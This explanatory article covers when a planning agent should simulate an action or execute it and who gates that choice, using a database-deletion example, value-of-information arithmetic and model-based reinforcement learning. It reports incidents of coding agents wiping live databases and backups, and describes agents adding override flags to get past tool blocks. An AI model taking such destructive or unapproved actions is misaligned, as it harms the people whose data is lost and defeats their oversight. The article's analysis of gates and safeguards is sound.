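# When a planning agent should simulate an action and when it should execute it, and who decides

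## What does it mean to gate execution in an agent that can also imagine outcomes?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Chess programs, warehouse robots and chatbots that can send email are all agents. Some agents can also work out beforehand what an action would probably do. At every step, such an agent chooses an action and whether to simulate it or execute it, which means carrying it out for real. A gate is the rule or process that determines whether a proposed action is executed, simulated first, returned for revision or stopped.

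The problem is old in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, because a robot can damage itself through its mistakes. It now also applies to LLM agents, which are large language models that act through tools such as a browser, a command line or a robot.

### One task and the words for it

Suppose a mail-order company asks an LLM agent to delete the records of customers who haven't ordered in seven years from its live database. The agent writes a command that deletes every customer whose last order came before 1 December 2019, and it expects to delete about 8,000 rows. But another 4,000 customers came from a shop that the company bought. They still order through that shop's own system, and the company's table lists their last-order date as a placeholder, 1 January 1970. The command contains no mistake, but it would delete about 12,000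 rows, a third of them for active customers.

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the rows in the tables, the invoicing program that reads them, and whether last night's backup worked. The agent sees only part of it. The *action* is the delete command. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, and a reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize its total reward over the long run. A sensible reward here would add a little for each stale record removed and subtract a lot for each active customer lost. An LLM agent usually gets an instruction in words instead, and "delete old customer records" doesn't include the penalty for losing active customers.

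A *policy* maps what an agent observes to what it does. A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state from a state and an action, whether it is a trained model, a hand-written program or a prompted language model. A *planner* is an agent that chooses actions by comparing their expected consequences.

### The simulate-or-execute loop

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that may consult a world model or ignore it. In its notation for the loop, E is the real environment, W is the world model, Sₜ is the real state at step t, and Tₜ is the agent's record of what it has tried and seen so far.

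1. From its record the agent A picks an action and a place to apply it: (cₜ, aₜ) = A(Tₜ), where cₜ is either E or W.
2. If cₜ = W, the world model returns a predicted state, Ŝₜ₊₁ = W(Sₜ, aₜ). The real state stays as it was, so Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ.
3. If cₜ = E, the action takes effect and the real state becomes Sₜ₊₁ = E(Sₜ, aₜ).
4. The action and its result, real or predicted, enter the record, and the agent chooses again.

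The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of steps. Only a real step can reach the goal, but imagined steps also count toward the limit. To look more than one action ahead, an agent can feed the predicted state back into W with a second action, then a third. This chain is called an *imagined rollout*, and it doesn't change the real environment, however long it is.

Real and imagined results go into the same record, so the record must also include the label cₜ, as it does in Qian and colleagues' algorithm. Without the label, the database agent could mistake an imagined deletion for a real one and report the job done. It could also mistake a real deletion for an imagined one and run the next command as if the data were still there.

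Looking something up in the live database also counts as choosing E. The agent might first count the rows that match its condition (E), then use the world model to predict what deleting them would do to the invoicing program (W), and then delete them (E). The count would be 12,000, and whether the agent stops to ask about the extra 4,000 depends on its policy.

### What execution gives, and what it costs

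Only execution provides ground truth, because the result of a real action reflects everything that affects it, including whatever the builder of the world model forgot. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of predictive models for agents, ranks real feedback as the most faithful kind, but counts it as a weakness that this feedback comes only after the action. The company would learn for certain what the action does to its 4,000 active customers only after it had lost them.

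Irreversibility is the most serious drawback. An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone, or if undoing them would be prohibitively difficult or expensive. On 28 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal project while repairing its structure. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on the tool maker's own blog, explains that Prisma planned such changes by replaying the database's history in a disposable "shadow" copy, which it wiped at the start of every run without asking. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma wiped the live database. In the notation above, the agent had chosen W, but the action was carried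 out in E.

Prisma dropped all 22 tables. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that two of them disappeared entirely because the outdated files the tool used to rebuild the structure did not include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, so only part of the loss was irreversible.

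How reversible a deletion is depends on facts that are not in the command. At PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, an agent sent the cloud provider a single request that deleted the live database along with the attached backups that should have made the deletion reversible. A 30-hour outage followed, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The provider's help rescued the company, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*, but no agent could have counted on that help beforehand.

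Slow execution is a drawback even when nothing breaks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, gives the example of agents that do machine-learning research, where a single training run takes hours. One such agent, FOREAGENT, predicts which of two candidate solutions is better instead of running every candidate.

The third drawback is interference, which occurs when execution changes something that other people or programs rely on, or the thing being measured. Even actions that look like reading can interfere. Anthropic found a case while testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes how some shopping sites turn every search query into a lasting public page, even when no product matches. An agent that types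 its working notes into such a site's search box therefore publishes them. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* likens these pages to the scent trails that ants leave for one another. The pages build up over repeated test runs, so later agents search a different web from the one the testers set out to use.

### Four ways of looking ahead

A planner can get its prediction from several sources, and on the customer database they would give different answers.

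A *learned model* is trained on recorded triples of state, action and next state. Its designers choose whether it predicts the whole next state or only the change. Li and colleagues find that predicting only the change is common for web pages, which run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) even though a typical click alters only a few elements. A model trained on the company's earlier clean-ups would probably predict a loss of about 8,000 rows, because none of those clean-ups involved the placeholder dates.

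A *language model* can describe an action's outcome without being trained on the task. Li and colleagues describe WebDreamer, which prompts a general-purpose model to predict what page a click would produce. *Memphis* (2026) goes much further and uses GPT-6.1 Sol to simulate everything outside the agent under test: workers, shops, a client, traffic and the passage of time. The instructions require the simulator to keep events physically plausible, so each person is in one place at a time and parts move only when someone carries them. They also forbid it to skip a setback because the agent's plan is good. Every call starts a new session, and only the simulator's own notes carry over from one call to the next.

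A language model asked what the delete command will do might well answer that it will remove customers without an order since 2019. That answer restates what the command was meant to do and misses the placeholders. To catch them, the model would need to look at some rows. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) allows for this by giving a language world model a stored copy of the state. Before it predicts an outcome, the model may make up to eight read-only requests per action and preview effects on the copy, without contacting the original environment.

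In a *cloned environment*, an agent runs an action on a copy, where it does no harm, instead of predicting the outcome. Qian and colleagues did this for their games and robot tasks, copying the current environment and applying the hypothetical action to the copy. This made the forecasts accurate, which suited a study of whether agents use forecasts well. A *sandbox* is a copy in which actions run but cannot affect the original. A sandboxed copy of the customer table would lose exactly 12,000 rows, but it would not include the bought shop's ordering system or the customers who telephone to complain.

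A *dry run* runs the action's own procedure in a mode that reports what it would change without changing it. Commands that preview an action differ in how much of it they execute. In the database system PostgreSQL, putting EXPLAIN before a delete command shows how the system would carry it out, with estimates. Adding ANALYZE gives measured times and row counts, but it gets them by executing the command. The rows are therefore deleted unless the user follows the manual's advice to open a transaction first and roll it back afterwards.

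### Imagining in order to act, and imagining in order to learn

An agent can consult its world model when it has to choose an action, or it can practise in the model beforehand and later act on what it learned. The established names for these, used by Alver and Precup (2022) in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, are decision-time planning and background planning. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* illustrates decision-time planning with a web agent that is about to click "Purchase". The agent uses its model to predict the resulting page and changes its plan if that page contains an unintended charge. In background planning, the agent trains on predicted pages like this one. Dyna, an early reinforcement-learning design, mixed real and imagined experience in training. Li and colleagues describe a recent system, DreamGym, that trains web agents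 entirely against a model that predicts states and rewards.

The difference between decision-time and background planning matters for a gate because decision-time planning produces a forecast for the specific command and table, which someone can inspect before the agent acts. With background planning, there may be no forecast to inspect, since the agent deletes a table because deletion worked in the many databases it imagined during training. Errors in the world model also spread further with background planning, because a wrong training signal affects every later decision the policy makes rather than a single decision.

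### The parts of a gate

In the bare loop, the agent picks cₜ itself, and whatever it sends to E happens. A gate turns the pair (E, aₜ) into a request. Handling the request takes four parts: a *proposal* of the action, a *prediction* of its result, a *decision* based on both, and *enforcement* of that decision. In the customer task, the agent could propose the deletion, a trial on a copy could predict the loss of 12,000 rows, and an employee who expected 8,000 could reject the deletion. A database account that lets the agent read but not delete could enforce the decision.

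One program can contain several of the parts. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) the planner drafts a series of tool calls, runs them through a world model and revises them. A language model or a fixed algorithm then selects the plan to execute. Li and colleagues describe a looser arrangement in which the agent proposes an action, a world model predicts its outcome, and a separate judge accepts the action or sends it back. The successive versions of Prisma that Madden describes distribute the parts differently from both.

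| Arrangement | Proposal | Prediction | Decision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop in Qian and colleagues | Agent | Cloned environment | Agent | None |
| Prisma 6.15, most destructive commands | Agent | None | A person, by consenting | The tool refuses until then |
| Prisma 8, updating a development database | Agent | The tool lists the operations that would destroy data | Whoever accepts that list | The tool runs only what is on the list |
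| Prisma's remote runner (announced in July 2026) | Agent | Trial on a duplicate of the live database | Whoever holds the access token | Only the runner can change the database |

Enforcement is the part that designers most easily leave unsettled. Madden points out that many database tools block a dangerous command with an error message that names the option for overriding the block. An agent intent on finishing its task will add that option, so the agent still decides whether the command runs. A tool also can't restrain an agent that holds the database password, because the agent can connect to the database directly. The remote runner would take the password away from the agent, but the agent could still approve its own migrations if the company gave it the token.

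Madden, who makes a replacement tool and so benefits from this view, regards losses like the one in July as failures of tools rather than of agents. Antipov blames both the agent, for making an error, and the developer, for letting it run dangerous commands on the live system without isolation, restricted permissions or manual confirmation. His account fits the facts better, since the agent did confuse two databases, and any one of those measures might have kept that mistake from doing harm.

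The *gate holder* is the person, model or program whose decision the gate enforces. For the customer records, it might be the agent itself, an employee, a second language model, or a short program that blocks any deletion of more than 10,000 rows. If the agent's account can delete rows without approval, the other three can only advise the agent.

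## When is it worth simulating first, and when is it better to act?

The gate holder for the customer database can let the deletion run, refuse it, or simulate it first. Decision theory compares such choices by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the deletion is worth 10 to the company if it is harmless and −500 if it removes active customers, and that 5% of commands like this one are harmful. Running it at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5. Refusing changes nothing, so it is worth 0. A gate holder who can't find out more should therefore refuse, even though the command is probably harmless.

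### What a forecast is worth

A perfect forecast would let the company run the harmless deletions and refuse the rest, which is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Since refusing is worth 0, the company should never pay more than 9.5 for a forecast. This way of pricing information goes back to Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966. The *value of information* is the expected value of the best choice after seeing a result, minus the expected value of the best choice without it:

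VOI = Eₒ[maxₐ E(U(a) | o)] − maxₐ E(U(a))

Here a is a choice, U(a) is what that choice turns out to be worth, o is the result, and Eₒ averages over the possible results.

Howard calculated the value of facts that come from outside. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that the same idea applies to what a decision-maker gains by thinking, and that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald laid the foundations for this in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their *value of a computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all that computing. Once no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and carries out the action that looks best. An imagined rollout inside a language model is a computation of this kind. A trial on a cloned database is closer to Howard's outside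 facts, because the clone contains rows the agent has never seen.

Apart from the time and compute it takes, a simulation can't be worth less than zero to a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it. It is worth zero if the same choice is best after every possible result, because the value of that choice, averaged over the results, is the same as it was before the simulation. So a simulation is worth running only if at least one possible result would change what the gate holder does.

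Programmers can easily make the mistake of scoring a check by how much it lowers the expected harm of the proposed action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this rule in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. If the action is held fixed, the check's possible good and bad results average out to the harm expected beforehand, so the score is never above zero and a gate that uses it never checks anything. The score has to account for the agent's option to refuse the action after seeing the result.

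The most informative simulation is not necessarily the most valuable. Suppose the deletion is equally likely to take two minutes or three. Simulating it to find out which would supply one bit of information but be worth nothing. Simulating whether the deletion affects active customers would supply only about 0.29 bits, since the answer is probably no, but would be worth 9.5. Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation* that a rule that always picks the most informative computation can pick one with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value.

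### The break-even catch rate

Real simulations are sometimes wrong. Suppose a simulation flags 90% of harmful deletions (its catch rate) and 10% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate), and running it subtracts 0.5 from the expected value. The gate holder deletes only if the simulation raises no flag. Harmless deletions that go ahead add 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55, and harmful ones that go ahead subtract 0.05 × 0.1 × 500 = 2.5. After subtracting 0.5 for the simulation, simulating first has an expected value of 5.55, which is better than refusing.

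At a catch rate of 60%, the misses subtract 0.05 × 0.4 × 500 = 10 and the total falls to −1.95. Refusing is better, and the company should save itself the simulation. The break-even catch rate c makes the total zero:

8.55 − 25 × (1 − c) − 0.5 = 0, so 1 − c = 0.322 and c ≈ 68%.

This is because deleting is worthwhile only if the probability of harm after a clean result is below 10/510, or about 2%. A clean result from the simulation with a 90% catch rate lowers that probability from 5% to 0.6%. A clean result from the one with a 60% catch rate lowers it only to 2.3%, so the gate holder should refuse the deletion whatever the result. False alarms matter less here, since an extra percentage point of catch rate adds 0.25 to the expected value, while an extra point of false alarms subtracts 0.095.

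An imperfect simulation stops being worth running once the stakes are high enough. With the 90% simulation, the company should delete without simulating if a harmful deletion would cost less than about 32, and simulate first if it would cost between 32 and 1,610. Above 1,610 it should skip the simulation and refuse, because even a clean result would leave too much risk. Wang and colleagues prove that every imperfect check has such an upper limit, and that an expensive one may never be worth running. In their example, an agent stored a delivery address sixty days ago. It might reasonably send printed documents there unchecked, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and decline to send it if nobody can confirm.

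They also built a gate that does this arithmetic for each proposed action. On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, the gate spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs, and both had a 0% rate of harmful approvals at the gate. On AppWorld, another set of tasks, a reduced version of the gate saved 21.3% but completed slightly fewer tasks.

The calculations above value one check at a time, which can mislead. One simulation with a 60% catch rate is useless to the company, but two catch 84% of harmful deletions if their errors are independent. Deleting only after two clean results is worth 2.70, after subtracting the cost of both simulations. An agent that looks only one computation ahead would never run the first. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) find in *Selecting Computations* that such agents tend to stop too early in general, because it often takes more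 than one computation to change a decision. They also prove that the average number of computations in an optimal policy can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For the database, that limit is 9.5 / 0.5, or 19 simulations.

### A simulator that shares the planner's mistake

The two weak simulations were worth running because one could catch what the other missed. If both miss the same cases and raise the same false alarms, the second uses resources without adding information, and acting on their joint approval is worth −2.45.

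The same thing can happen between a planner and its simulator. Suppose the world model, like the agent, treats 1 January 1970 as a real order date. It then predicts a clean deletion whether or not those customers are still active. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm after an approval is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the probability beforehand, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. A simulator that can't tell the two situations apart has c = f, and the formula reduces to p. The risk was 5% before the approval and it is 5% afterwards. If the simulator approves everything, a gate holder who trusts it ends up with −16, the value of deleting blindly minus the price of the simulation.

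Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, measured how close language models come to this. They used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where a planning program could compute the best of four actions. Three open models scored the actions with and without a note describing what each would lead to. Notes with the true result raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, while notes the model wrote itself changed it by at most 1.2. The models did use the notes, since swapping them between actions lowered accuracy. But a model's own notes either repeated information the model already had or were wrong about whether the action would work at all, which usually decided the choice. The smallest model, Llama-8B, described 86% of the failing actions as successful.

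Predictions by a different model did help. Notes written by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5 points. But Qwen is also much more accurate on its own (85.3% against Llama's 67.7%), so the gain may come more from Qwen's ability than from its being a different model.

Over whole games, however, Qwen's own simulations raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as true observations did, although two-thirds of the objects it predicted finding weren't there. Notes that only restated what the agent had seen earlier produced two-thirds of the gain. Thinking can therefore help without adding facts, because an agent doesn't always use the information it already has. This helps an agent that loses its place in a long task, but it gives a gate holder little reason to trust the agent's own forecast that a deletion is safe.

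### Waiting before an irreversible choice

The company can get some information by waiting, without running a simulation. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for putting off an irreversible decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that a government can preserve or convert to farmland. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it later proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while converting it later is worth 140 in either case. A government that waits can choose the better option once it knows the forest's value, which it can't do if it converts the forest now. The *quasi-option value* is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better immediate commitment.

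Suppose the company will merge the two shops' database systems next month, and the merger will show whether anyone still uses the old records. Waiting is then worth 9.5, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting can be the best choice even when acting now looks good. If only 1% of such deletions were harmful, deleting at once would be worth 4.9 and waiting 9.9, so the company should wait unless the delay loses it more than 5. Bernanke (1980) reaches the same rule for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, where a business should commit only when it would lose more by waiting than the expected information is worth. Under this rule, always avoiding irreversible actions would also be a mistake. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher never held that an irreversible action must be wrong.

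Waiting gains nothing if the company won't know more next month, and sometimes it does harm. In OECD's example of climate policy, governments may be unable to recover money spent on controls, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that builds up while they wait. The company would be in a similar position if an intruder were copying the old customer records, because every hour of delay would expose more of them. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* notes that an opportunity can also disappear, so that no similar action is possible later.

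Simulating takes time too. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) tests an agent on simulated navigation tasks where each planned step delays arrival at the goal, and the agent learns when a quick reaction will do. Language-model agents are worse at judging when to simulate. Qian and colleagues found that access to a world model often led them to hesitate and over-analyse.

### Looking first, or trying it on a small scale

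A simulation starts from what the agent believes about the present, and the database agent's belief was wrong. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that agents address uncertainty about the present before they simulate. They distinguish *pragmatic* actions, which advance the goal, from *epistemic* actions, which mainly reduce uncertainty about the current state. For example, a car's world model may simulate several safe lane changes because its starting state has no car in the blind spot. Their proposed model keeps an explicit record of what is known and unknown, which the agent can query to find out whether it should check the blind spot first.

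Kumar and colleagues tested this on three text games. Every agent they tested did better with both belief queries and a check of whether an action was possible. In one game, an agent running Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The egg was already in the can, but without belief queries the agent ran out of moves searching kitchen furniture. With them, it got a list of places where the egg could be and eventually found it. However, the researchers had written the beliefs by hand from the game's rules, so the list left out places where the game never puts eggs. The experiments support giving agents accurate beliefs, but a company would still have to obtain those beliefs.

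Looking at the database takes little effort. If placeholder dates are the only way the deletion can go wrong, they affect a third of the matching rows. A random sample of ten rows would then miss all of them only (2/3)¹⁰ = 1.7% of the time. If we deduct 0.1 for the check and assume no false alarms, looking first is worth 8.97. But the sample only catches problems that are visible in the rows.

The rule that free information can't hurt also fails when looking changes the situation. Some laboratory tests, for instance, use up the only sample. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built 60 puzzles in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time to change one event, but can't change anything it has read. In half of the puzzles, the best policy leaves one record unread. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read that record in 56% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. Sonnet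 succeeded 67% of the time, against 91% for the best policy. When every record carried a note that reading it could make some changes impossible, Sonnet read the record in only 1% of attempts and Luna in 6%. Time travel is a strange test, but the result suggests that real tools should put such a warning on the read command itself, where the agent sees it while deciding whether to read.

If inspection can't show whether a deletion would be harmful, the company can try a small, reversible version first. It could hide 100 of the matching records for a week and restore them all if anyone tries to use one. Suppose this trial costs 2 in staff time and failed orders, catches 98% of harmful deletions, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

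| Choice | Cost | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0 | none | none | −15.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | all | all | 0 |
| Simulate first | 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 5.55 |
| Hide 100 records first | 2 | 98% | 2% | 6.81 |
| Read ten rows first | 0.1 | 98.3% | 0% | 8.97 |

With these numbers, the trial is better than the simulation unless the trial costs more than 3.26. Running both would be worse than the trial alone, at 6.31, because the company would follow the trial's result whatever the simulation predicted.

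Simulating first becomes more worthwhile as actions get more dangerous. Hay and colleagues note that a simulated trial usually takes the same amount of computation however bad the action is, while a real trial has the action's actual consequences. An agent can simulate deleting a whole table as easily as deleting one row, so simulation suits actions that are too harmful to try even once.

Some things can be learned only through a real trial, which Fisher and Hanemann call *dependent learning*. In their example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether the oil there is worth extracting. They doubt that such cases are typical, since biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. Where a trial is necessary, its value depends on how much can be learned from a small one. Hiding a single customer record for a week, for example,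 would probably reveal nothing.

### Where the numbers run out

The calculation needs a probability of harm, which the company may not have. Decision theorists call partial ignorance of the probabilities *ambiguity*, as *Decision Theory* explains. Ambiguity matters little if the whole plausible range leads to the same choice. The 90% simulation is better than deleting or refusing for any probability of harm between about 0.3% and 14%, so a manager who knows only that the risk is between 1% and 10% has enough information to choose the simulation.

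The catch rate is harder to bound. Past tests show how often a simulator caught familiar mistakes, but the placeholder dates were a new kind. The company can't tell from those tests whether its simulator would catch 90% of new mistakes or 60%, and the right choice is different at those two rates. More generally, Tuisov acknowledges that an agent with a wrong model of its uncertainty can also misjudge which computations are worth doing.

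Some losses have no agreed price. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, discusses losses that nothing can restore, or that no available remedy restores fully. Losing a customer's only record of a late parent's orders might be one. The 90% simulation justifies deleting after a clean result only if a harmful deletion costs less than 1,610, and people who can't agree on a price may still agree on whether it is above or below that figure. When both the size and the likelihood of an irreversible harm are unknown, Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends paying for an "option" to prevent it later, such as keeping the old records for another year at a known storage cost.

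The figure of 500 also excludes losses that the company doesn't bear. Suppose a harmful deletion costs the 4,000 customers another 2,000 in total, in lost warranties and order histories. Simulating and then deleting is still worth 5.55 to the company, but for everyone together the value is −4.45, and the deletion should not go ahead even after a clean simulation. Such an omission can matter more than any refinement in how uncertainty is treated. OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than conventional questions of valuation, such as how to count the benefits to the rest of the world.

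## How far can imagined outcomes be trusted?

A world model that only repeats what happened last time is right until something changes, while one that predicts new situations can be wrong from the start, and its errors tend to grow as an agent plans further ahead. Reinforcement-learning researchers have worked on both problems since 1990, mostly with mazes and simulated robots. Language models that simulate web pages or board games have both problems, as well as others specific to them.

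### Dyna

Dyna, the design that mixes real and imagined experience, dates from 1990. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, applies one learning rule to both. The version called Dyna-Q keeps a table of numbers Q(S, A), each an estimate of the long-run reward from taking action A in state S. At every time step, the agent does the following:

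1. It picks an action A, usually the one with the highest Q(S, A), and executes it.
2. It observes the reward R and the next state S′, and corrects its table: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)].
3. It stores the result in its world model: Model(S, A) ← R, S′.
4. It repeats an imagined update n times. Each time, it picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the stored result, and makes the same correction as in step 2.

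The step size α sets how far each correction goes, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

CMPUT 397's *Planning, Learning & Acting* (2019), a university worksheet, reproduces the usual demonstration, a maze with 47 positions and a reward only at the goal. Agents that learned from real steps alone (n = 0) took about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance. Agents that made five imagined updates after each real step (n = 5) took about five trips, and those that made 50 (n = 50) took three. Because only the last step earns a reward, an agent without imagined updates learns one useful step on its first trip and about one more on each later trip. Imagined updates pass the value of the goal back through all the steps the agent remembers, so an agent that uses them works out most of the route during its second trip.

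Imagined outcomes can be trusted most in this case. The maze never changes, an action taken from the same position always has the same result, and Dyna-Q simulates only actions it has already tried there, so every imagined outcome matches what would happen if the agent acted.

### A maze that changes

Sutton also tested what happens when the memories are out of date. In one experiment, a barrier closed the short route after 1,000 steps and a longer route opened. The agent's model still predicted that the short route was open, so the agent kept walking into the barrier, and each failure corrected part of the model. Dyna-Q agents found the new route after about 800 steps.

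In the other experiment, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old route continued to work. Plain Dyna-Q never found the shortcut, because its model still predicted a wall there. Planning therefore kept the agent on the old route, where it saw nothing that contradicted the model. An agent may never discover that a prediction is too pessimistic, because it avoids the action that would test it, whereas it acts on predictions that are too optimistic and soon discovers the error.

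A variant called Dyna-Q+ deals with this by adding a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for an action, where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last executed that action in that state, and κ is a small constant. Imagined updates pass the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent can plan multi-step routes to places it hasn't checked for a long time. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Before the maze changed, it earned slightly less reward than the others because its checks usually found nothing new, and Sutton notes that it would eventually do worse than plain Dyna-Q in a world that never changed.

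An unnecessary check in a maze wastes a few steps, but an agent that retried old deletions to see whether they were still harmful could do a lot of damage.

### How errors grow along a rollout

Most problems have too many states for a table, so the world model has to generalize from the states it was trained on to similar ones, and it makes small errors. In a long rollout these errors add up, because the model's second prediction starts from its first. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on the total. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which one step in the real world can multiply the distance between two nearby states. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε. After k steps, the error is therefore at most

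ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

Suppose each step of a rollout can multiply the existing error by at most L. If L is 1, the total error after ten steps is at most ten times the one-step error. If L is 1.2, the limit is about 26 times, and it grows faster with each further step. If L is 0.8, the total never exceeds five times the one-step error, however long the rollout. A model of a ball settling into a bowl can therefore be trusted over many more steps than an equally accurate model of a ball rolling along a ridge.

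The result assumes that the real world responds smoothly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists sharp discontinuities among the things that make long rollouts brittle, and software has many of them. For example, a single setting may determine whether a cloud provider stores backups with the live database, and therefore whether a deletion can be reversed.

Text has no obvious measure of distance, but similar arithmetic applies. Li and colleagues report that trained language models predict the next state with about 99% accuracy in ALFWorld, the game of household chores, and in a similar game about science experiments. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, every step in a 50-step rollout would be correct only about 61% of the time.

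### Why planners find the errors

A planner also makes errors worse by choosing among predictions, because it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. This happens even if the model is unbiased. Suppose ten plans are all worth 0, and the model's error for each is drawn separately from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest predicted value will be about 1.5 on average, and with a thousand such plans it will be about 3.2.

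Researchers call this *model exploitation*. A learning algorithm exploits a model more thoroughly than this example suggests, because it repeatedly adjusts its policy toward whatever the model overrates. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can look accurate on average over single steps and still produce rollouts whose flaws a policy learns to exploit.

If a company measures the catch rate of a gate's simulator on typical commands, the figure will probably be too high for commands that a planner chose with the same simulator. The planner will already have discarded the commands that looked bad in the simulator, so the harmful ones that remain are mostly those the simulator misses.

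### Short rollouts from real states

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) proposed model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which limits both problems. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens. It then picks stored states at random, runs k imagined steps from each with its current policy, and trains the policy on the results. Because the imagined steps start from real states at every stage of the task, the agent can practise the late stages without first imagining the earlier ones.

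The researchers proved a lower limit on how well a policy will do in reality:

η ≥ η̂ − 2r[γᵏ⁺¹d/(1 − γ)² + γᵏd/(1 − γ) + km/(1 − γ)].

Here η is the policy's real long-run reward, η̂ is its reward under the mixture of real and imagined steps, and r is the largest reward for one step. The *policy shift* d measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the real data. The *model error* m measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones in the states the current policy visits. The terms with d shrink as rollouts get longer, because the training data reflects more of what the current policy does. The term with m grows, because longer rollouts contain more of the model's mistakes.

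After k imagined steps, another step improves the guarantee only if γᵏd is greater than m, where d is the policy shift and m is the model error. With γ = 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.10, the guarantee improves for up to six steps when the model error is 0.095, up to 69 when it is 0.05, and not at all when it is above 0.10.

Janner and colleagues first derived a more cautious version, which used only the model's error on the old policy's states and added 2d to cover whatever might go wrong in new ones. Under this version, an extra step always does more harm than good, so the best rollout length is zero and the agent shouldn't use the model at all. To find out whether such caution was necessary, they trained models on one policy's data and measured the errors as the policy changed. The errors grew more slowly when the models had more training data. This measurement justified using short rollouts,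 and making more predictions with the model could not have replaced it.

In the original tests, model-based policy optimization (MBPO) learned from less real experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed about as well as the best model-free methods. It is still in use. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations often train on 5 to 20 imagined transitions for every real one once the model has proved somewhat reliable, and keep the real ones in the training data to counter the model's bias.

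### Disagreement as a reason to stop

MBPO trains several models, called an *ensemble*, and picks one at random for each imagined step so that the policy can't rely on the mistakes of any single model. Later methods also measure how much the models' predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where training data is sparse, so a large difference suggests that the agent should stop imagining and return to real data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting its rollouts accordingly.

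In a simple illustration from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble on records from only one of two slot machines. The ensemble's disagreement about the payout was about ten times as large for the other machine as for the one it was trained on.

Disagreement between models reveals missing training data but not misleading data. Five models trained on the mail-order company's earlier clean-ups would probably all miss the placeholder dates, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the deletion was safe.

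### Longer rollouts since 2025

The usual advice after MBPO was to keep rollouts short, but Ni, Derman and colleagues found a reason to use long ones when an agent learns only from recorded data. At the end of a rollout, the agent adds an estimate of future reward, which tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions. The agent multiplies this estimate by γᴴ, where H is the length of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 13% after 200. A long rollout therefore relies less on the inflated estimate and more on the rewards the model predicts at each step.

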